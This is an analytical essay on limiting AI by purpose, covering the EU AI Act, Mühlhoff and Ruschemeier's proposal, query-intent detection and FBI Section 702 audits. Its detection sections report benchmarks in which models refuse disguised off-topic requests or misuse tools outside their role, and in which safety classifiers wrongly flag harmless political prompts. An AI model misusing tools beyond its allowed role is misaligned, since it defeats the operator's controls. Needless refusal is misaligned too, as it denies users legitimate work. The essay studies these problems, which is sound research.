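Under the GDPR, the organisation that wants to reuse data decides first whether the new use is compatible. A regulator may later disagree, and a court may overrule the regulator, as happened to Digi. By then the organisation may have been using the data for years. A list written by a legislature has the same problem, as the Trans Union case shows.

A list of permitted purposes for AI would need a body with the power to decide what each entry covers, preferably before anyone relies on it. If the list allowed "diagnosis and treatment", that body would have to tell a clinic whether this included correcting its software, and tell its supplier whether it included improving the version sold to other clinics. The FTC staff's opinion letters did this for credit reports, but they did not bind the courts. The European Data Protection Board answered the Irish regulator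 in about three and a half months, which is quick for such disputes, but it left whether a particular model has a new purpose to be decided case by case.

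## Which AI proposals and laws already limit use by purpose?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close the GDPR's gap for anonymous models by attaching a purpose to the model itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from the seller's intended use, and American proposals would sort uses into tiers with different duties. Of these, only Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would forbid every unapproved use.

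### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier define their rule in two forms. The first, for models, lets people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second, for datasets, lets developers train a model only if they can prove why the data was originally collected, and if the model's training and use follow that purpose.

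Their example of the depression detector built from volunteers' voices shows why they need one rule for models and another for datasets. Suppose the researchers remove the volunteers' identities from the data, and the finished model reveals nothing about any of them. An insurer could buy the model and run it on calls to its hotline, which the rule for models would prohibit. It could also acquire the anonymised recordings and train its own model, which the rule for datasets would prohibit. As evidence that this could happen, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to reports in 2023 that UK Biobank, a health research database, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

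The GDPR would not stop the sale of the anonymous model, though it would apply again once the insurer scored a particular applicant. The applicant could refuse to let the insurer analyse her voice, but she would then probably not get the policy.

*KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hiring system with a component that predicts hepatitis B. The system only decides whether to invite an applicant to an interview, and it never displays or stores the prediction. A rejected applicant might not learn that the component had played a part and could hardly prove that it was there. This is a good argument for controlling the transfer of a model as well as its use, because a sale leaves a contract and a payment as evidence.

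The volunteers can't solve the problem by exercising their own rights, because the insurer can apply a model trained on their recordings to people who never agreed to anything. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want a democratically accountable body to decide which purposes are acceptable, taking into account the effects on everyone.

The rule would also hinder some welcome uses. Suppose a neurologist wants to adapt the depression model to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease. Many of the volunteers would probably approve, but they gave their recordings for psychiatric research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether a new purpose must match the old one or only be compatible with it. They consider the GDPR's compatibility factors much too vague to adopt.

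### Tracing the data and registering the model

Anyone who trains or reuses a model would have to look both backwards and forwards. Looking backwards, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call "backward accountability", means tracing the training data to its origin and finding out its original purpose, even if several companies have owned it since and someone has removed the names. A developer that could not establish that purpose could not use the data.

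Looking forwards, the developer would assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the developer does not intend. If the developer finds a possible high-risk use, such as selecting job applicants, it would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest giving this role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

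A developer would need the authority's permission before publishing the weights of a registered model. The authority could instead require hosted access and hold the developer responsible for admitting only suitable users. If the weights were published, everyone who used, changed or republished the model would remain bound by its stated purpose. That duty would be very hard to enforce for a downloaded model, so the power to require hosting is probably the most useful part of the scheme.

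The forward-looking duty lets the company assess its own risks, a weakness that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise in the AI Act. A hospital that didn't consider insurers, whether by oversight or by choice, would have no high-risk use to report and no reason to register. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing a list of model types that always need registration, such as voice models that predict illness.

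This has the form of a permissible-purpose rule. But each model would have its own short list of permitted purposes, based on the history of its data, whereas Congress wrote one list for all credit reports.

### A model trained on web text

The rule works best for a model with one task and one source of data. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models built for specific tasks, usually called predictive, from generative ones. A large language model is generative, and its developer may have trained it on billions of web pages written by people who wanted very different things.

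Suppose a model's training data consists of a recipe, a court judgment, a shoe advertisement and a teenager's request for advice about her parents. If the model may be used only for purposes that all four writers shared, it is effectively banned, because they shared none. If any purpose that at least one of them had is allowed, people can already use the model for cooking, legal argument, selling and consolation. With a few billion more pages of training data, this second rule would allow almost any use.

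The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of an American technology think tank, urged the UK's data protection regulator not to apply the purpose limitation principle to general-purpose generative models, arguing that their potential uses are unknown by definition.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that a provider can't sensibly define the purpose of a general-purpose model in advance, but in their 2024 paper they argue that such models should also be bound to specific purposes if they pose a systemic risk. This would rule out models open to any purpose. They propose that a democratic process draw up a list of permitted purposes, users and settings for these models, and they leave the detailed list to a separate work.

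This answer avoids the problem of web text by no longer tying the permitted purposes to the data. A legislature or public body would set them, as happens with credit reports, and the teenager's reason for posting would no longer matter. The argument about keeping faith with volunteers therefore no longer applies, and the case for the rule rests on the power that a model gives its owner over other people.

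Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would also be a drastic change. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots on the basis that customers can ask them anything, but each use would be illegal until somebody listed it. A broad entry such as "writing and research" would allow most of those uses, but also an insurer's research. The proposal can't really be judged on general-purpose models until somebody writes the list.

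### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act ties most of its duties to a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that the concept comes from EU product safety law. A ladder manufacturer, for example, states what its ladders are for, and the safety rules depend on that use.

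Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Its provider must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Some AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as certain medical devices, is also high-risk.

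Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Act therefore allows the insurer to use a depression score if the insurer meets the duties for high-risk systems and other laws permit the use. The provider would have to record why any personal data used for training was originally collected, but the Act would not require the system to serve the same purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard this as the main gap in the Act. The stalker has no duties as a user because the Act's definition of "deployer", its term for a user, excludes people who use AI for purely personal activities.

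Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. A few of these bans depend on setting and purpose. An employer may not use AI to infer call-centre workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but this ban does not protect the customers they speak to.

In 2026 the EU added a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. The quoted text also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

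These new bans depend on what the system produces and, for images of adults, on consent. The user's reasons make no difference, so nobody has to establish them. A provider of a general image generator also can't rely on having intended only innocent uses. It must build in adequate safeguards against the banned images. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

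The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the part of the Act that depends most on purpose. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the date of the latest ban.

| Part of the Act | What triggers it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | Particular practices, some only in certain settings | February 2025 |
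| Duties for general-purpose models | The kind of model, with more duties for the most capable | August 2025 |
| Nudification and child abuse material | What the system generates | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | The intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | The product and its safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The Act as a whole combines a ban list with graded duties, so it permits any use that it doesn't mention.

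### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer can easily ignore the purpose a provider writes down. Under Article 25 of the Act, a person or company that changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Suppose a software firm sells a program that summarises documents, and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank job applicants. Annex III lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The software firm is no longer the provider of that system, though it normally has to give the agency the information and technical help it needs to comply.

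Article 25 puts responsibility on the company that chose the new use and knows about it. The FCRA instead requires each reseller to check its customer's purpose before handing over the report. Under Article 25, the agency can change the purpose without asking anyone, as long as it then does the required compliance work, so the software firm may never find out about the change.

The agency may also find that work difficult. It would have to document how the system works and what data went into it, but the software firm may have built the system on a language model from a third company. The high-risk duties for recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so an agency that changes a system's purpose today takes on very few obligations.

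### Why general-purpose models have their own chapter

The Commission's original draft of the Act, from April 2021, assumed that each system would have a purpose its provider could state. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that assumption much harder to defend. The Act's preamble gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose AI because they can readily perform many different tasks (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 99 Example of AI model with general-purpose*).

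The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that other companies build on them. Every chatbot would have been high-risk if legislators had treated all possible uses as intended, and the largest AI companies would have had few duties if no use had counted. Under the Act, all providers of general-purpose models have to prepare technical documentation and a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

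Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. The Commission can also designate smaller models. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* lists the main extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from cyberattack. A hiring tool that uses one of these models can also be high-risk because of its purpose.

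As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the data would put it well above. By the same formula, a small voice model with 300 million parameters and a billion units of audio needs about 2 × 10^18 operations, and the threshold is more than five million times higher.

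Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that no single number can measure a risk to society, and that smaller models have caused many of the known problems with discrimination and privacy. They are right about the depression detector, but Annex III would still cover an insurer that used it. The threshold is a capability rule inside a law that otherwise depends mostly on use. It is meant to catch models whose uses nobody can list, but it does so only roughly. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also note that the Act's criteria for designating a systemic-risk model are mainly technical, with no reference to misuse for different purposes.

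### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

A provider of a general chatbot can avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. CEE Legal Matters raises the question of whether a provider that allows such uses automatically becomes a provider of a high-risk system. If that is possible, a cautious lawyer would advise the provider to forbid those uses.

This largely works. The definition of intended purpose relies on the provider's own documents, so a clear exclusion is good evidence that the provider did not intend the system for recruitment. An employer that ignores the exclusion and ranks applicants with the chatbot may become the provider under Article 25. If the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it also no longer has to hand over documentation to a customer who does so.

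But the definition also covers advertising and sales statements, so a company can't safely forbid recruitment in its terms while advertising the product to recruiters. The background-check websites that the FTC pursued had tried something similar, posting disclaimers on their sites while aiming search advertisements at landlords. Excluding a use also doesn't affect the bans in Article 5 or the duties for general-purpose models.

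An earlier draft, proposed in December 2022 by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, was stricter. It would have exempted providers of general-purpose systems if they excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. The exclusion would not have counted if they had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system, and providers that learned of misuse would have had to act against it. Unfortunately, the final Act does not contain this test, which would have given providers a reason to enforce their own terms.

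The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can fall on people who don't know they have them. A manager at a small company might paste twenty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. On a literal reading of Article 25, her employer could become the provider of a high-risk system. The company is unlikely to write the required technical documentation for such a small task, and a regulator is unlikely to find out that it should have.

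### American proposals for tiers

American proposals to regulate AI by use tend to impose stricter duties on uses that could do more harm. An early 2026 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum argued for tiers of this kind. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, also wants regulators to concentrate on the uses that affect society most, but points out that there is no widely accepted way to identify them.

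A tiered rule might place no duties on the linguist who studies accents, require the hospital to test its screening tool and have a doctor review the results, and allow only licensed operators to use software that imitates a voice well enough to fool a bank. The insurer would probably fall into an upper tier and could go ahead once it had met that tier's duties. A tiered rule therefore imposes graded duties, although its top tier can work like a ban or a licence.

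Unlike a closed list, a tiered rule usually puts unforeseen uses in the lowest tier, where few duties apply. This is much better for the linguist and the radio archive, but worse for anyone harmed by a new use before regulators move it to a higher tier.

General-purpose chatbots are no easier to assign to a risk tier than to an intended purpose. One conversation can move from editing an email to choosing which tenant to accept, so the provider can't know in advance which tier will apply. Most of the duties for the riskier use then have to fall on the customer.

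Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, limited AI by purpose, covering decisions in eight areas, including jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It required companies that built or used AI as a substantial factor in these decisions to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. A chatbot that answered consumers' questions was outside the high-risk category if its usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless it was a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

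### The nearest thing to a closed list

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a closed list of permitted purposes for general-purpose AI. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier found in 2024 that only the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act directly restricted the purposes for which people may create and use models. The EU has since added to those bans.

The EU has adopted a closed list of permitted purposes for one narrow area, the reuse of health records. The list is part of the European Health Data Space, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cited as a model for their own proposal before the EU passed it in 2025. Most of its rules on reusing health records apply from March 2029. Permitted purposes include monitoring public health, producing statistics, teaching and scientific research. Researchers have to apply to a public body for a permit, so somebody independent considers their purpose before they work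 with the records.

The regulation also names forbidden purposes, such as excluding people from insurance. Its closed list of permitted purposes already rules these out, but naming them should prevent an insurer from arguing that its pricing project counts as statistics or research, much as Trans Union argued that marketing was a legitimate business need.

The permitted research includes training AI, and researchers may take anonymous results away. It is doubtful whether the list of permitted purposes would still bind an anonymous model once researchers had taken it away. If it does not, a hospital could train a depression detector for an approved purpose and an insurer could later buy it, the sale Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier set out to prevent.

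## Can anyone tell what a query is for?

Unlike a researcher applying for European health records, someone who queries an AI model usually gets an answer within seconds, and the provider may have little but the text of the query to judge its purpose by.

### The same words for opposite ends

Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot for an email telling colleagues that a form is due today and asking them to open the attachment. A criminal who wants to break into the company's network by phishing, which means sending deceptive emails, asks for the same email, word for word. The manager attaches a form and the criminal attaches malware, but the model sees neither attachment.

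Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* uses the same example to show that a reasonable technical safeguard is sometimes impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which deal with the malicious part directly.

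Some material, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever the user wants it for, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues more generally that safeguards in the model sometimes make sense. But a safeguard against such material, like the EU's nudification ban, restricts content rather than purpose.

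Users often say what they want something for, and models can take this into account. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested how well 20 models do this on 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Models often failed to answer all three versions of a task safely, and small changes in the wording of an ambiguous request could make a safe answer unsafe. Vague, general answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe too. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that.

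Newer models may score higher, but even a perfect score would only show that a model responds correctly to the purpose a user describes, and a criminal can claim a benign one.

### Purpose as part of a plan

To check a stated purpose, an auditor needs a definition of when an action is for that purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing proposed in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

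The action must contribute something to the plan. If a doctor is already certain of a diagnosis, sending the patient's record to a specialist does nothing to help reach one. But the plan doesn't have to succeed. A doctor who orders a scan that reveals nothing still ordered it to reach a diagnosis. The action also doesn't have to be the only option, since the doctor might have asked a specialist instead of ordering the scan.

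The researchers tested this definition on 187 people, using a hospital rule that let staff share records with outside specialists only for treatment. In one story, a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient, but the treatment failed, and 95% of participants said the case worker had obeyed the rule. In another, the case worker shared a record only to cut costs, but the specialist treated the patient successfully, and 71% said the case worker had broken the rule. Most participants judged by the plan rather than the result, though the stories' explicit mention of the plan may have influenced them.

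To make the definition precise, Tschantz and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. Every action also gets a score, r, for how well it serves the purpose. The best plan has the highest expected total:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

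Here E means the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The researchers also exclude plans with pointless extra steps, even if those steps don't lower the score.

An auditor builds this model for the permitted purpose and works out which sequences of actions could belong to a best plan. If the logged actions don't match any of them, the person was not acting only for the permitted purpose.

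### Auditing a physician

In the researchers' main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He may send patients' records there only for treatment. After taking an X-ray, he can make a diagnosis immediately 90% of the time. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which works 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 points, and γ can be set at 0.9 for illustration.

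Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear but the physician sent the record to his practice before making the diagnosis. An immediate diagnosis would have scored 12, but the delay reduced the score to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Nobody planning only for treatment would have sent the record, so the auditor has found a violation.

Now suppose the X-ray was unclear. Sending the record has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and doing nothing scores zero, so a physician who cared only about treatment would send it. A physician who cared only about the fee would send it too, so the audit is inconclusive.

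Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance, because some other purpose could almost always have produced the same actions. They don't think this matters much, since the physician is at least doing the right thing, even if for the wrong reason. This is reasonable for the X-ray, because the patient gets a test she needs. It is much less reassuring for AI, where the harm often happens after the last logged action. An office manager could have made the same request for an email as the criminal, and the provider never sees the malware.

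The result reverses if the rule instead forbids one purpose, such as profit. An auditor can then clear a physician whose actions no profit-seeker would have taken, but can't prove that any other physician broke the rule. This gives a permissible-purpose rule an advantage over a prohibited-use list, because the auditor doesn't need to discover the real purpose to show that the permitted one doesn't explain the actions. Similarly, Nayab did not have to work out why Capital One wanted her credit report.

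The same reasoning can be applied to record lookups. Suppose a physician can read the records of everyone in a region, most of whom he will never treat. With a spare half hour, he could read one person's record, which helps only if that person comes to him, or study medical literature, which helps whoever comes. If treatment is his only purpose, he should read the record only if

(chance that this person comes) × (benefit of reading) > (chance that anyone comes) × (benefit of studying).

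Say there is a 97% chance that somebody will come.

| Whose record he reads | Chance that this person comes | How many times more useful reading must be than studying |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with an appointment | 90% | 1.08 |
| A neighbour with no appointment | 1 in 10,000 | 9,700 |

The first lookup is easy to justify, but the second is almost impossible to justify. The researchers' simulations gave a similar figure of about 9,700 for a typical patient in a large hospital. They suggest turning this into a simple rule that physicians may read a stranger's record only if they have reason to think the person is much more likely than average to need their care. However, if the neighbour does have an appointment, the rule would still allow the physician's lookup even if he is mainly curious about her.

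This method needs a model of everything the person could have done. In the simulations, the model had 1,088 situations when a physician could remember two past actions, and an audit took up to 27 seconds. With three past actions, it had 16,250 situations, and an audit took up to 70 minutes. Computers have become faster since 2012, but nobody could list the situations open to a chatbot user, who might have almost any purpose. The method also assumes perfect planning, so an honest physician who plans badly could look guilty, a problem the researchers acknowledge. Their follow-up, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), adds an explicit account of information to the model but keeps planning as the test of purpose.

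### Purpose labels in databases

Databases can apply a purpose rule without modelling anyone's plans. In purpose-based access control, each piece of data has a label that lists its allowed and prohibited purposes. Users state a purpose with each request, and the system checks it against the label. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges the purposes in a tree, with specific purposes below general ones.

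Suppose a shop's label on a customer's details allows administration and direct marketing but prohibits marketing by email.

| Stated purpose | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Allow | It is a kind of administration |
| Marketing by post | Allow | It is a kind of direct marketing |
| Service updates by email | Refuse | They are a kind of email marketing |
| Direct marketing | Refuse | It is too general, because it includes email |

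The last decision is useful because an employee can't get around the prohibition by stating a broader purpose.

The system also checks whether the user's job permits the stated purpose. Administrators can narrow that permission, for instance to employees who send service updates, or to business hours. But an employee who may send service updates can state that purpose and then look up a former girlfriend's address. Tschantz and colleagues criticise the method for this, and for not explaining how to decide which purposes belong to which jobs. They also note that it resembles the practice at some hospitals of letting physicians open any record, to avoid delays in emergencies, and relying on later audits to catch abuse.

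With a general-purpose model, the first check fails as well. A customer's address can be labeled with its permitted purposes because it exists before anyone asks for it and has only a few uses. A model produces its answers on request, so only the model itself can be labeled in advance, and that label would have to list nearly every purpose.

Labels still work on the data and tools that a company connects to a model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this on three models with 200 tasks designed to get them to use tools outside their role. When the researchers told a model which tools it could use, it used forbidden ones 4% to 37% of the time. When they hid the forbidden tools from the model, the rate was zero. A hospital could restrict access in this way to keep a scheduling assistant away from psychiatric notes quite reliably, but not to control what a doctor does with an answer based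 on notes the doctor is allowed to see.

Newer proposals have a similar limit. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns each user request into a short-lived certificate, which allows an agent only the tools the request justifies. The certificate does not prove that anyone will use the returned data for the right purpose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that one agent action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services, so even the access checks are hard to make complete.

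Another method makes data unreadable to every model except one. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that an authorised model still classified 80.2% of them correctly, while other models' accuracy fell to about 0.1%. They present this as a way to enforce purpose limitation, but it ties the data to a model, and anyone who can use that model can use the data for any purpose the model serves.

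### Classifiers for topic and intent

Providers can also use software to judge each query, most simply by checking its topic. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that converts each question and the most relevant documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The assistant rejects the question if its average similarity to those documents is below 0.3. This would exclude a request for a cake recipe, but it couldn't distinguish an engineer from a saboteur if both asked the same question about signals.

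A company can instead tell a general model to stick to one job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 such jobs, including scheduling medical appointments and helping bank customers. They then asked the models on-topic questions, plain off-topic questions, and off-topic questions reworded to look relevant.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
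|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Two of the best models of 2025 were already good at staying on topic. Adding a reminder of the job after each question improved weaker models and raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions to 85%. But the same reminder cut a small Gemini model's acceptance of on-topic questions from 97% to 57%. Since stronger models can do well, keeping a model on topic now looks like a manageable engineering problem. Doing so would help a purpose rule by excluding uses unrelated to the stated purpose.

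Judging intent is harder, even for people. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked annotators to read 1,275 prompts chosen because they confused existing classifiers, describe what each user wanted, and decide whether the request was harmful. When two people judged the same prompt, their agreement on harm scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their verdicts matched the labels in an earlier dataset for only 72% of prompts. People would probably agree more often on ordinary prompts.

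Classifiers trained to describe the user's intent before judging harm performed better on five other tests, so asking about intent is useful. But the annotators had only the text, and nobody asked the users what they had wanted. Even a classifier that always agreed with the annotators would get the intent wrong whenever a user had misled them.

Classifiers also tend to react to sensitive subjects. *TWGuard* (2026) examined 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts that the classifier Qwen3Guard had flagged, and 18 were about politics. In one, the user asked for a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

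False-alarm rates vary widely between classifiers. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compared classifiers on the same 238 harmless prompts, and one flagged 85 of them (35.7%) while another flagged one (0.42%). With so few prompts, the second classifier's true rate could easily be 2%. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) set each classifier to flag at most 5% of safe items. The best one caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. Responses may be easier to classify because they contain the harmful material itself, though checking the response wouldn't help with a phishing email.

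### One million queries

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 1,000 are out-of-purpose. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be right.

The same calculation can be made with the published error rates.

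| Detector | Out-of-purpose queries caught | Honest queries flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Best classifier in Ovalle and colleagues, on requests | 78.6% | 5% | 786 | 49,950 | 1.5% |
| Best classifier in *COGNIT-Guard* | 98.4% | 0.42% | 984 | 4,196 | 19% |

These rates are probably too optimistic for a purpose rule. The researchers measured them on content that breaks a safety policy, and that kind of violation is often visible in the text. An insurer's request for a depression score, made outside the permitted purpose, looks just like a hospital's.

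If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 10,940 flags in the first example, the work would take about 365 hours, or nine working weeks. Blocking every flagged query would avoid this work, but it would turn away more than ten in-purpose queries for each out-of-purpose one. Flags are much more reliable where misuse is common. If 100,000 of the million queries were out-of-purpose, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A provider could therefore use it more confidently on accounts it already has some reason to suspect.

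### Judging accounts instead of queries

A provider can learn more from the same detector by counting flags for each account. AI Snake Oil makes this point about after-the-fact investigations, which can draw on hundreds of queries from one customer.

Suppose the million queries come from 10,000 accounts with 100 queries each, and 20 accounts are responsible for all the misuse, each making 50 out-of-purpose queries and 50 honest ones. An honest account will get one false flag on average, while a misused one will get about 48 flags. If the provider investigates accounts with at least ten flags, it will almost certainly find all 20 and no others.

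Real detectors won't perform as well as the calculation suggests, because it assumes that false alarms fall on honest accounts at random. If a classifier flags queries about politics, a political scientist may set it off every day. The provider would have to look at what the flagged queries have in common and perhaps ask the customer about them. It could then record the explanation so the customer doesn't have to repeat it.

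Account history also helps much less when each misused account makes only a few out-of-purpose queries. If 1,000 accounts each made one such query, a misused account would average about two flags and an honest one about one, which is too small a difference to act on. This problem applies to the nurse who looks up one stranger, and to a company that divides its queries among thousands of false accounts, unless the provider can link those accounts. A person can also spread a task over many harmless-looking queries, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that checking individual actions is not enough to check purpose.

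The number of queries a customer sends can reveal misuse without any judgement about intent, but only if the stated purpose implies a rough quantity. It could have done so with the ChoicePoint customer who claimed to be an apartment landlord. A customer whose stated purpose is "writing and research" could plausibly send any number of queries, so a narrow purpose is easier to audit as well as harder to stretch to cover other uses.

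Evidence from outside the log can settle cases that flags and volume cannot. AI Snake Oil gives the example of investigators tracing posts from a social media disinformation campaign to an account. Each request might have looked like ordinary political writing, but the campaign shows what the writing was for. By then the posts have been published, so this kind of evidence is better for punishing misuse than for preventing it.

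## What have audits of stated search reasons found?

Some government databases already require a permitted purpose for every search and log the searches for auditors. The best-documented example is the FBI's store of messages intercepted under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section, enacted in 2008, let US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners. FBI staff can search these messages for an American by name, telephone number or email address.

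### Three conditions for a search

The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists three conditions that a search must meet. The person must be looking for foreign intelligence, must know specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some, and must design the search to return little else. The second condition makes the first much easier to audit. An agent who is curious about his neighbour can claim to be looking for foreign intelligence, but he would also have to cite facts that connect the neighbour to a foreign power.

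Lawyers in the department's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI, review these searches. They found few problems until about 2016, when violations began to rise. Many came from batch searches, in which one person runs a long list of names with a single justification. EFF, a digital rights group, describes a hypothetical from a court opinion in which the FBI suspects that somebody at a government contractor is selling information about classified technology, so it searches for all 100 employees. The suspicion may be well founded, but it gives no specific reason to search for any one of them.

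In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the search rules every year, found that the FBI's practice violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The FBI did not require staff to write down why they had searched for an American, although the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) did. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the court was willing to accept a simple remedy, in which the FBI would log these searches and record the basis for them. The FBI agreed only after appealing and largely losing.

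### From a menu to written facts

From 2019, FBI employees who searched for an American had to give a reason before they could read any messages. They could type one or choose from a menu of common reasons, such as the person being the subject of an investigation.

Staff continued to commit serious violations, including searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and members of Congress. The Anchorage Daily News (2023), citing a court opinion, reported that one analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because the analyst thought the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Even if the campaign was a target, that did not justify searching for every donor.

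In September 2021 the court questioned whether choosing a reason from a menu counted as a written statement of facts. An entry such as "subject of an investigation" could apply to thousands of people, so an auditor had very little to check. That autumn the FBI began requiring a typed explanation with specific facts.

A default setting caused many other violations. The FBI's systems searched Section 702 data along with other files unless the user opted out, because the designers worried that staff would otherwise miss a threat. Some staff searched intercepted messages without knowing it. The FBI reversed the default in the summer of 2021 and made several other changes over the next three years.

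| Date | Change | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | Users must opt in to search Section 702 data | Accidental searches |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches | One bad decision could cause thousands of violations |
| Autumn 2021 | Typed facts replace the menu | Stock reasons |
| March 2022 | Senior officials must approve searches about politicians and journalists | Improper searches on sensitive subjects |
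| September 2023 | Users must give the reason before the search runs, and a lawyer must approve every batch | Some staff had found ways to read results without giving a reason |
| April 2024 | A lawyer or supervisor must approve every search about an American, and the Justice Department must audit them all | Congress wanted stronger checks |

### Fewer searches and fewer violations

The number of searches and the rate of violations both fell steeply. The counts below come from the inspector general and, for 2025, from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The violation rates cover only the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed.

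| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans | Reviewed searches that broke the three-part standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | No figure |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No figure |
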